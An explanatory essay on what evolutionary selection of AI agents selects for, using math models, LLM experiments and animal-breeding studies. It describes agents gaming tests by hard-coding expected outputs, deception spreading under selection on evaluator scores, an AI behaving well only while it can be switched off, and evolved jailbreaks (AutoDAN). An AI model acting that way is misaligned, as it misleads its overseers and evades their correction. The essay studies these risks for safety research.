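# What population-based selection of AI agents selects for, and whether survival implies good behaviour

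## How agents are selected from a population, and what the question means

Population-based selection is a family of methods for building artificial-intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers make many variants of a program, test them all, discard the poor performers, copy the good ones with small changes, and repeat the process, sometimes for thousands of rounds. The idea comes from natural selection. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s on problems from operations research to trading strategies. In the 2020s they began to apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. An agent here is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions.

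The agents left at the end have survived every round of testing, but it is not obvious what their survival shows. An agent can last because it does the work its builders wanted, or because it scores well without doing that work. In a small population, some variants will also survive by luck alone.

### The selection loop

*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) describes one of the oldest forms of the cycle. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, spread widely over the possibilities. It evaluates each candidate, picks parents from the better ones, and combines and mutates their descriptions to make offspring. It repeats these steps with each new generation until a candidate reaches the goal or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

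In an invented example, ten agents run on the same language model and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Each agent tries to repair twenty faulty programs, and automatic tests check each repair. Agents A to J pass the tests on 18, 16, 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 7 and 5 programs. After each round, the engineers delete the three lowest scorers and replace them with a copy of each of the three highest, with the prompt reworded.

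When a repair is hard, Agent A's prompt leads it to look up the test inputs and write code that returns the expected answers for just those inputs. Only 8 of its 18 passes are real repairs, while all of the other nine agents' passes are real. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that rewording a prompt never changes how the agent behaves.

| After round | Agents descended from A | Average programs passing the tests | Average programs really repaired |
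|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.3 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 18.0 | 8.0 |

Both averages rise at first, because the first deletions remove agents that were bad at the job by any measure. After the third round only descendants of A and B remain, and between those two the test score and the real repairs point in opposite directions. Engineers who look only at the test scores see steady progress throughout. A ranking by real repairs would have eliminated A in the first round. (In an actual run some rewordings do change behaviour, so the trick could also turn up in a population whose founders all lacked it.)

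The target property is what the people running the selection want, which in this case is real repairs. They cannot easily count real repairs, so they count passed tests, which makes the test score a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The test score is also the selection criterion, which determines which variants stay. In other cases, the criterion may be a contest, a judge's choice or simply staying alive. A's trick is specification gaming because it meets the criterion as written but misses what the engineers wanted the criterion to secure.

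Fitness is the number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves under a given selection rule, and it does not measure merit. In the first round A leaves two, counting itself, D leaves one and J leaves none. Engineers often use the word for the score itself, as Vié and colleagues do when they define fitness as performance at a task or in an environment. They also note that nature has no explicit scoring function, whereas most genetic algorithms have one.

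Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a loop much like this on a real model. Each run had twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero dropped out, and the researchers replaced each with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

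Over 25 rounds, averaged across ten runs, accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second it fell from 37% to 10%, while average output shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The second market's rules neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. However, agents that wrote out their working got more sums right and paid for the extra words, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew of this link. The result shows that selection can change a trait the payment rule ignores, but not how often this happens in tasks where no one has noticed such a link beforehand. Strategic behaviour by the agents cannot explain the result, because they had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule.

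The experiment also had a control that removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy there still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it may mean that the model rewording the prompts tends to write ones that encourage careful work. If so, some of the first market's improvement was not due to selection. Chance alone also eliminated most of the founding lineages in the control, leaving on average fewer than seven of the twenty by the last round.

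### What varies and what the copies inherit

In a genetic algorithm, each candidate has a genotype, a string of symbols that encodes it. The string may hold the instructions of a program or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Offspring inherit pieces of their parents' strings with a few random changes. In the plain version, nothing a candidate learns during its life goes back into the string. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this kind of inheritance Darwinian, and call it Lamarckian when offspring also receive what their parents learned.

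Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), is closer to the Lamarckian kind. Several networks train side by side, each with its own training settings, such as the learning rate, which governs how large a correction the network makes at each step. At intervals the program overwrites a lagging network with the weights and settings of a better one, randomly perturbs the settings, and resumes training. It compares the networks only on their performance so far. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes a drawback of this greedy selection. A good hand-tuned schedule often keeps the learning rate high for much of the training, and population-based training can produce worse networks than such a schedule does. The current score is the proxy used to select for the target property, which is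 the final score.

Evolution strategies also work on weights, but they keep no survivors. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, describe the version that researchers now use on language models. From one set of weights θ the program makes N altered copies, θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a random vector and σ sets the size of the alteration. It scores every copy, rescales the scores against the rest of the population, and updates the original weights:

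θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙεₙ

Here r̂ₙ is the rescaled score of copy n and α is the step size. The program then discards all N copies and carries a blend of their random changes into the next round, weighted by how well each copy scored. The only "survivor" whose behaviour we can ask about is therefore the updated model. Hayes and colleagues report that earlier work on language models succeeded with a population of 30, although researchers had long assumed they would need thousands.

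The newest methods do not change the model's weights. An LLM agent consists of a model and a scaffold, meaning the code and tools around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Language-model-driven evolution uses an LLM to write variants of prompts, code or whole scaffolds. Such methods can be used to improve performance or to defeat safeguards. Among the systems that Pilgrim and colleagues list, PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt evolve prompts that raise scores in a given domain, while AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

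The agents in such a population usually all run on the same model, so selection is among ways of steering that model, and the losers would have done much of what the winners do. The variation also comes from an LLM with its own tendencies, so it isn't random. A control without selection therefore matters more here than in a genetic algorithm that flips bits.

### Survival filters and self-revision

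Two other processes are also called evolution but support different conclusions. One is the survival filter, an environment that removes failing agents without copying the survivors. Removal alone can raise a population's average, but no later agent inherits anything, so the process cannot build on a success. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations of LLM agents under survival pressure, in which deaths shrink the population available for study. Attacks made up 9–14% of actions even at moderate pressure, and they disappeared in another condition where every agent survived but only some reproduced. The study attributes all the observed behaviour, both friendly and hostile, to the model's earlier training rather than to selection, and treats it as a response to the situation described in the prompt.

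Standard accounts of natural selection require reproduction and heredity, which a survival filter lacks. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that requirement. In its simulations, units that never reproduce change their surroundings so that the surroundings produce more units of the same type, but a plain survival filter includes no such process.

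The other process is self-revision, in which a single agent rewrites its own instructions or code after feedback, without any culling of rival agents. Most of the literature on "self-evolving" agents is about this process. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines such an agent as one that repeatedly modifies its own components and decides what to change and when, without human approval at each step. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) likewise uses the term for agents that keep learning from real-world feedback.

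Self-revision involves a kind of selection among drafts. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) analyses it in terms of variation, selection and retention, and finds that when an LLM reflects on its own work, the same model both proposes the changes and judges them. We can infer almost nothing about a self-revising agent from the fact that it is still running, because it had no rivals to outlast. Unlike the agents in the simulated market, it also sees its feedback, so it can aim directly for a higher score. Some systems combine self-revision with selection among agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code and an outer loop keeps the successful versions.

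It also matters who sets the criterion. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criterion and control which variants get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which no one sets it and variants persist if they obtain resources, users or copies. How much safety a breeder's control provides is in dispute.

### Three claims inside "survivors behave well"

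The weakest claim is that survivors are competent at what the selection tested. This is usually true, but confirming it requires a second measurement, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck and tends to fall on a retest.

A stronger claim is that the survivors behaved well during selection. In the invented example, all ten final agents are competent at passing tests, but each faked more than half of its passes. Checking this claim requires looking at how the agents got their scores, by reading records of their reasoning, inspecting their code, or using a measure that was not part of the selection criterion.

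People most often want to claim that survivors will keep behaving well with other tasks, partners or environments. This is a claim about generalisation, meaning that a behaviour persists in settings that played no part in selection. The usual evidence is a held-out test, whose results never influence which variants survive. If a team picks the variant that did best on the held-out test, the test becomes another selection criterion.

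Even careful held-out tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can evaluate complex evolved systems only by their outward behaviour, and that this limits testing for such failures. For example, an agent with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something disastrous on each task has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without incident. More intense selection does not help if the criterion is wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent that searches through more variants under a wrong evaluation target only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner.

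"Good behaviour" also has to be defined as something a study can measure. Measurable properties include honesty (whether an agent's reports match what it did), rule-keeping (how often it breaks a stated rule), cooperation (what it gives up for others in a game) and doing the intended task, as judged by a check the agent could not cheat. Agents can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the market that charged by the token, every agent submitted an answer in every round, as instructed, but by the end nine answers in ten were wrong. A study that measured only compliance with that instruction would have missed the errors.

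### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. The Price equation, for example, splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Whether real agents meet a model's assumptions has to be measured. Animal breeding experiments involve real heredity over many generations and can show that breeding for one trait shifts others that the breeder ignored, but they can't show which traits occur together in a language model.

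Researchers can often work out exactly how a winning evolved program, robot or game player won. One clear case of specification gaming proves that it happens, but a collection of cases can't show how often, because people write up the striking ones. Experiments that select LLM agents by score can show whether the gains carry over to held-out tasks of a similar kind. They provide evidence about honesty or rule-following only if the researchers measured those too.

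To attribute a behaviour to the selection criterion, researchers have to change the criterion while holding the starting population, the method of variation and the budget fixed. Experiments that compare selection rules are meant to do this. The two simulated markets come close, although Pilgrim and colleagues say they did not design the markets to isolate a single cause. When agents compete or cooperate with one another, an agent's fitness depends on who else is in the population. Experiments with such agents can show whether cooperation lasts among the partners present, but the result may change with different partners.

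Observing simulated worlds and deployed systems comes closest to the conditions people worry about but offers the least control. Observers see which agents lasted but seldom get a full record of those that disappeared. They also have trouble separating the effect of selection from behaviour the underlying model already showed before selection.

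## What mathematical models of selection show

Survival changes the odds that an agent is good only if good and bad agents survive at different rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (survival rate of good agents ÷ survival rate of bad agents)

Suppose that 20% of agents are good, and that a good agent survives a round of testing with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.6. Out of 1,000 agents, 180 of the 200 good ones and 480 of the 800 bad ones survive the first round, so 27% of the survivors are good, not much more than the original 20%. Each round multiplies the odds that a survivor is good by 1.5. After ten independent rounds, about 75 agents remain, and roughly 70 of them (94%) are good. This doesn't require copying any agents, so the rule also applies to a survival filter.

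The 94% figure assumes that the rounds are independent, with each bad agent passing any given round with probability 0.6. The same pass rate could also arise if 60% of the bad agents have a trick that always works on this test and the other 40% always fail it. If the ten rounds repeat one test, and each agent (good or bad) gets the same result every time, no agents are removed after the first round and the figure stays at 27%.

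A mixture of the two cases is worse. If 40 of the 800 bad agents have a trick that never fails, and the other agents pass or fail at random as before, the survivors after ten rounds are about 70 good agents, 40 bad agents with the trick and 5 other bad agents, so 61% are good. After twenty rounds only 38% are good, because good agents still sometimes fail by chance and agents with the trick never do.

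If the rounds never test the behaviour in question, good and bad agents survive equally often, and the share of good agents stays at 20% however many rounds there are. Selecting agents for arithmetic, for example, does not change the share that leak passwords unless the two traits are correlated. Selection can also favour bad agents. If an honest agent loses points for admitting that it could not finish a task, good agents might survive a round with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.9. Ten independent rounds would then reduce the share of good agents from 20% to 7%.

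In practice, no one knows the two survival rates. A team could estimate the rate for bad agents by planting known bad ones among the candidates and counting how many survive, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of bad behaviour the team thought to plant.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Once engineers copy the survivors, the make-up of the population also depends on how many copies each variant leaves and how faithful the copies are. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two. In the form that Harris (2026) derives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it reads:

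change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x^sel (z′ − z)

Here z is any numerical trait, f is a variant's fitness and f̄ is the population's mean fitness. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The sum is the copying term. It adds up the differences between the average trait value z′ among a variant's offspring and the parent's value z, each weighted by the variant's share x^sel of the offspring.

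Suppose a population has 60 honest agents with fitness 1.0 and 40 deceptive agents with fitness 1.5, and every copy is exact. Mean fitness is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The honest agents produce 60 of the 120 offspring, so their share falls from 60% to 50%, and the selection term is −10 percentage points.

| Generation | Honest share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
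| 2 | 40% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 31% | 1.35 |

Setting z equal to fitness gives a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. With exact copying, mean fitness changes by Var(f)/f̄ per generation. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. In the example, the variance starts at 0.06 and mean fitness at 1.2, so mean fitness rises by 0.06/1.2 = 0.05 in the first generation. This rise comes entirely from deceptive agents replacing honest ones.

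Inexact copying can cancel this. Suppose that one in five offspring of a deceptive agent is honest, for example because rewording the prompt removed the deceptive tactic. The copying term is then +10 points in the first generation, so the honest share stays at 60% and mean fitness stays at 1.20 in every later generation. The control in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market removed agents at random, which was in effect an attempt to measure the copying term alone.

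Fisher's theorem also requires each variant's fitness to stay fixed while the population around it changes. Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* repeats a textbook example in which fitness changes. Some bushes evolve trunks and spread as trees because their shade weakens and kills their neighbours. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another, and each puts energy into its trunk that the bushes put into fruit. Every plant then leaves fewer offspring than the original bushes did. Agents that gain by exploiting other agents could likewise spread until they all do worse than the original population did.

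The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. The result in the example depended entirely on the figures I chose, 1.0 and 1.5, and I could as easily have given the honest agents the 1.5. For real agents, someone has to count the copies to get these figures.

### Selecting on a proxy

Engineers usually rank agents by a proxy and hope that high scorers also have the target property. How well this works depends on the errors in the proxy. If the score and the true value both follow bell curves and have correlation ρ, an agent's expected true value is ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 100 agents scores about 2.5, so its expected true value is 2.0 if the correlation is 0.8 and 1.25 if it is 0.5. Under these assumptions, selecting on a weak proxy still helps, but searching more agents brings diminishing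 returns. The best of 10,000 agents scores about 3.9, and its expected true value at a correlation of 0.5 is only 1.9.

But the correlation has to hold among the finalists, not just in the starting population. Among the program-repairing agents, it no longer held once only A's and B's descendants were left.

Bell-curve errors are also a favorable case. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values get rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, so that a single extreme error can outweigh everything else. Suppose a score measures true value perfectly, except that one agent in 1,000 has found a scoring bug. Finding the bug is unrelated to ability, and the boost it gives varies so widely between agents that the agent with the largest boost always wins.

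| Agents searched | Winner's expected true value, no bugs | Winner's expected true value, with bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

There is usually no bug among 100 agents, but there is almost certainly one among 10,000. The winner is then an average agent that gets a huge bonus from the bug.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, keep only candidates whose U exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If V and X are independent and X has a heavy tail while V's is much lighter, the expected V of the selected candidates falls back to the average before selection. If X's tail is thinner than any exponential,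 as a bell curve's is, and V has no upper limit, their expected V grows without bound.

Whether the proxy's error is independent of the true value matters as much as the tails of their distributions. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed and the proxy is exact except for candidates near the average. These candidates' scores include normally distributed errors with a wider spread than the true values. The errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates tends to zero, the population average, because at very high scores, mediocre candidates with lucky errors far outnumber excellent ones.

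El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and still finds a strong effect when the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. It classes light-tailed errors as benign, but the counterexample above shows that this does not hold for every kind of dependence.

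Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, models trained to predict how people would rate a text. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about the tests that engineers use to select agents. The researchers also doubt that errors and true values are independent in practice.

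Many agent tests have a maximum score, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but cheating that earns full marks does similar damage. If one agent in 10,000 earns a perfect score honestly and one in 1,000 earns it by cheating, a team that keeps only perfect scorers will keep about ten cheaters for every honest agent.

### Why robust variants can beat fitter ones

When copying is inexact, the variant with the highest fitness can lose to a less fit one whose altered copies also do well. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because they picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genotypes sit close together. Offspring of a genotype on a tall, narrow peak soon end up lower down, while offspring of one on a low plateau mostly stay at about the same height.

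Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve. In the long run a population on the peak grows each generation by the factor

λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that can mutate, and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. Take two traits. A peak of height 2.0 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives λ = 0.76, so the population on it shrinks. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide as a mutation (ν = 0.01) gives 1.09. The lower peak wins, even though its best member has little more than half the fitness of its rival's. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have borne out the prediction.

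For language-model agents, this would favour a prompt that still works after rewording over one that scores higher but only in its exact wording. Evolution strategies also tend to favour robust solutions, since they too depend on how well altered copies score. This robustness is useful to engineers, but bad habits can have it too. If a cheat survives rewording and a careful working method does not, this kind of selection would favour the cheat.

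### When agents design their own successors

Random mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI system that designs its successor may produce something with almost nothing in common with itself. Harris therefore replaces the fitness landscape with an infinite tree. Each program proposes successors with probabilities determined by its code, and no program ever appears twice. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. This is breeder selection, except that the breeder does not choose what the variants look like.

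In this setting a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its future. What counts is the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program, let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations, and take

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness across generations. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an ordinary average of 1.25 but a geometric mean of 1, so it doesn't grow in the long run. A lineage with a steady fitness of 1.1 grows to almost seven times its original size in twenty generations and crowds out the first. A program can therefore leave many descendants for a long time even though its lineage's share of the population is shrinking toward zero.

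Harris then shows that fitness need not rise. In the simplest case, every program proposes exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself. There are no alternatives to select between, so fitness can fall to zero. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out, because the copying term dominates.

Fitness rises under a condition Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and nearly all programs end up close to it. This resembles the engineering practice of never deleting a good version. A weaker condition requires only that each program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but mean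 fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper bound, even locking cannot prevent large numbers of very unfit programs from appearing repeatedly.

High fitness is good for people only if fit programs are useful. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, expected usefulness settles at the level typical of programs with maximum fitness, which could be bad. The proof assumes locking, a fitness bound, and that usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits. The result doesn't apply if a single failed program can cause unlimited damage, because a population can converge on high fitness and still occasionally produce a failure.

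The result most relevant to honesty concerns an agent whose fitness is the sum f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that an agent can combine any level of capability with any strategy for deception, and that successors inherit the two independently. Under locking and a fitness bound, the population then converges to the maximum of both. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the population converges to a fitness of 13, which an agent can reach only by maximizing both.

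The proof depends on those assumptions. If deception took effort away from real work, the combination of 10 and 3 might not exist, and the best reachable total might involve little deception or a lot. The model also leaves out how agents communicate, how they respond to what people do, and the merging of code from different lines.

As a remedy, Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on an automatic benchmark, instead of by human judgement, so that deceiving a human evaluator would bring no advantage. He calls this provisional and says that agents might still exploit the benchmark, as language-model agents selected by automatic scores have done. The model cannot show that the remedy works, because applying the remedy in the model amounts to assuming that f_D is zero. Deception may also become an advantage again if agents that game the benchmark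 do better by hiding it from the engineers who maintain it. A proper test would start two populations from the same agents, select one by human judges and the other by automatic scores, and measure deception in both with a check that was not used to select either.

### Simulated populations under alignment tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when developers repeatedly test models for alignment (whether they behave as their evaluators want) and build the next generation from those that test well. The simulation uses abstract models, not language models. Each model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value (its real effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks on a test). Each test question activates some of the beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated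 ones. Models with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, and true value is not used in the choice.

A "deceptive" belief here is one with a negative true value and a positive signal. It need not involve lying. If values and signals follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the expected share of such beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share of beliefs that initially look fine on the test but do harm is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 17% at a correlation of 0.5, 10% even with a fairly good test, at 0.8, and zero at 1.

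After selection on the signal, the deceptive share averaged 35% over 50 runs when the correlation was zero, up from the expected 25%, because selection removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, harmful or not. When the correlation was perfect, the deceptive share ended at zero.

The final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of settings for how strongly the score influenced reproduction. Stronger selection mostly brought the population to a similar result sooner. These runs had no mutation, so selection could only change how common each of the starting bundles was, and chance determined much of the rest.

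In another set of runs, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: benign ones, which look good and are good; neutral ones, with slightly positive values and signals; and deceptive ones, which look exactly as good as the benign ones but do harm. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was about 32%. When it supplied 50%, the final share was 55%. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, whereas the 32% includes any belief with a negative value and a positive signal. The neutral cluster is close enough to zero to supply some of those, so part of the gap between 10% and 32% probably existed before selection began.

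Adding mutation made selection far more effective at raising scores. Under the strongest selection, the average final score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. With mutation, average true value fell slightly as selection got stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083, even though the populations got much better at the test.

Eicher also tried changing the tests. Making them cover more of the possible beliefs did not significantly change scores. Replacing questions over time to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered average true value. Evaluators who gradually got better at telling good beliefs from bad ones cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, though test scores fell too. The largest reduction, 8.7 points, came from combining better evaluators, changing questions and mutation. True value rose in those runs and scores stayed about the same. (The paper's conclusion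 claims a significant improvement in scores as well, which its own statistical test does not support.)

Eicher did not test the ingredients in pairs, so it is unclear which of them are necessary. The simulation also represents "better evaluators" by directly setting a higher correlation between signal and true value. The runs therefore show that a better proxy would help, which the math of proxy selection already implied, but they don't show how to get one.

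Harris and Eicher both include deception in their initial models and let offspring inherit it. Neither says how often a language model that rewrites prompts or code would produce a deceptive variant, or whether the deception would survive the next rewrite. If such variants almost never arise, or are usually lost in copying, selection has little to amplify. The two papers show what follows if deception is available, heritable and rewarded, but all three conditions still need to be measured in real agents.

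### Whether selected agents pursue fitness

Besides which behaviours spread, it matters what the selected agents are trying to do, if anything, because that affects how they act once selection stops. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposes looking for theorems about which kinds of agent a broad class of environments will select. These theorems would describe an agent's basic design, such as whether it has goals or a model of the world, and what form those take.

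Coherence theorems are his leading example. They show that if an agent faces a series of bets, and no other strategy would do at least as well in every outcome and better in some, then the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. An agent that doesn't choose this way can lose resources for nothing, so selection should tend to remove it. Another example is the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory. When winnings carry over from one bet to the next, the bettors who come out ahead in the long run bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money. As with Harris's lineage exponent, this is because growth multiplies, so long-run growth depends on the geometric mean.

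We can infer little about good behaviour from these theorems, because honest and dishonest agents can both be coherent, and "as if" describes an agent's choices, not its internal workings. Wentworth himself thinks that the existing coherence theorems make assumptions too strong for real agents. For instance, they assume that the agent has no internal state, such as memory. Without that assumption, the result is a compromise between several utility functions instead of a single one. A reviewer in the comments adds that coherence alone does not imply that an agent pursues goals. Another reader, a couple of years later, had seen little further research.

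People worried about AI often argue that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, that humans now use contraception, and that an AI optimised for human values may likewise end up pursuing something else. Sotala disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. A breeder who likes pale moths might breed all 36 moths with two copies of a "light" gene variant, three quarters of the 48 with one copy, and half of the 16 with none. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark one from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) likewise argues that fitness can be read as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions.

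Sotala argues that selection gave humans a mix of desires, for sex and children among other things, rather than a desire for fitness itself, and that humans still pursue that mix. People limited their families long before modern contraception, and most still have or want children. On this view, an AI selected steadily for one thing should, if anything, pursue it more reliably than humans have pursued their mix of desires.

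A commenter called leogao accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion, replying that the old drives persist but lead to different results in a new environment. For example, an AI might want something unrelated to people and please them only because they can switch it off. It would behave well throughout selection and stop behaving well once people could no longer switch it off, even though its aims had not changed. Sotala grants that behaviour may drift when circumstances change, but he rejects the stronger claim that the human case shows AI behaviour will by default change catastrophically.

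Others have questioned the comparison for different reasons. A commenter on the same LessWrong post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, argues that a dragonfly with a brain large enough to reason about its fitness would be less fit, so selection can work against the explicit pursuit of fitness. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled observes that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, so any account of its target depends on which organisms one counts. Another participant in that discussion asked what difference this made to the argument about AI.

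For agents selected by a score, leogao's case is the hard one. An agent that behaves well for its own sake and an agent that behaves well only while someone can switch it off survive every round at the same rate. By Bayes' rule, surviving more rounds therefore doesn't change the odds between them. Telling them apart requires a test in which the second agent would have a reason to act differently.

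## What breeding experiments show, and how far biology carries over to AI

The mathematical models assume that a trait is heritable and advantageous. Breeding experiments test both assumptions in live animals. In the experiments below, on beetles, hens and foxes, researchers chose which animals would breed, so all of them are examples of breeder selection. The experiments differ in whether researchers selected individual animals or whole groups, and in what the researchers measured.

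### Flour beetles selected by the vial

In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not run out of food. Many biologists doubted this, because an animal that holds back leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that does not. Michael Wade tested whether selection among groups could change group size anyway. He reported the results in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) and *An experimental study of group selection* (1977).

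Each treatment had 48 vials of flour, and each vial started with 16 adult flour beetles. Wade counted the adults after 37 days and used them to start the next round, for nine rounds in all. In the high-population treatment, he took the vial with the most adults, divided them into as many groups of 16 as he could, and moved on to the next highest vial until he had 48 new vials. In the low-population treatment, he did the same starting from the vial with the fewest. In the control, every vial founded one new vial, so selection could act only among the beetles inside each vial.

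The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this to selection within vials, which can favour beetles that do well at the expense of others. Founding every vial from 16 beetles also causes some inbreeding, which may have contributed. The selected lines differed from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200%. Selection among groups was therefore strong enough to work against selection within them.

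In follow-up tests, Wade found that the low-population lines had changed in the number of eggs laid, the time the young took to develop, adult body weight and cannibalism. Their populations stayed small partly because beetles ate eggs and other young before they could grow up. Wade was testing whether group size would respond to selection, so this counted as a finding. But if he had selected for a low adult count as a proxy for restrained breeding, the cannibalism would have been specification gaming.

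### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the harm. In 1982, William Muir began trying to breed this behaviour out of White Leghorn hens. As he describes in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), he housed each cock's daughters in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

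Within a few generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens kept one to a cage (9.1%). Yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen, counting every hen that started the year. Most of the gain came from longer survival, which rose from an average of 169 days of the year to 348, while the laying rate of living hens rose by less than a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days.

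Genes may not explain the whole improvement. It came very fast, and because the control hens lived alone, comparing against them could not show whether conditions in the shared cages had also improved over those years. A companion study by Craig and Muir (1996) gives a better comparison because it kept the selected hens in shared cages alongside a commercial strain bred largely for individual performance. Many more of the commercial hens died from pecking.

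A breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts ignores the eggs that a bully stops her cage mates from laying. Suppose that nine peaceful hens in one cage lay 240 eggs each, while in another cage a bully lays 280 and her eight injured cage mates lay 120 each. The breeder would choose the bully, although her cage lays 1,240 eggs in total and the peaceful cage lays 2,160. A breeder who compared whole cages would choose the peaceful hens.

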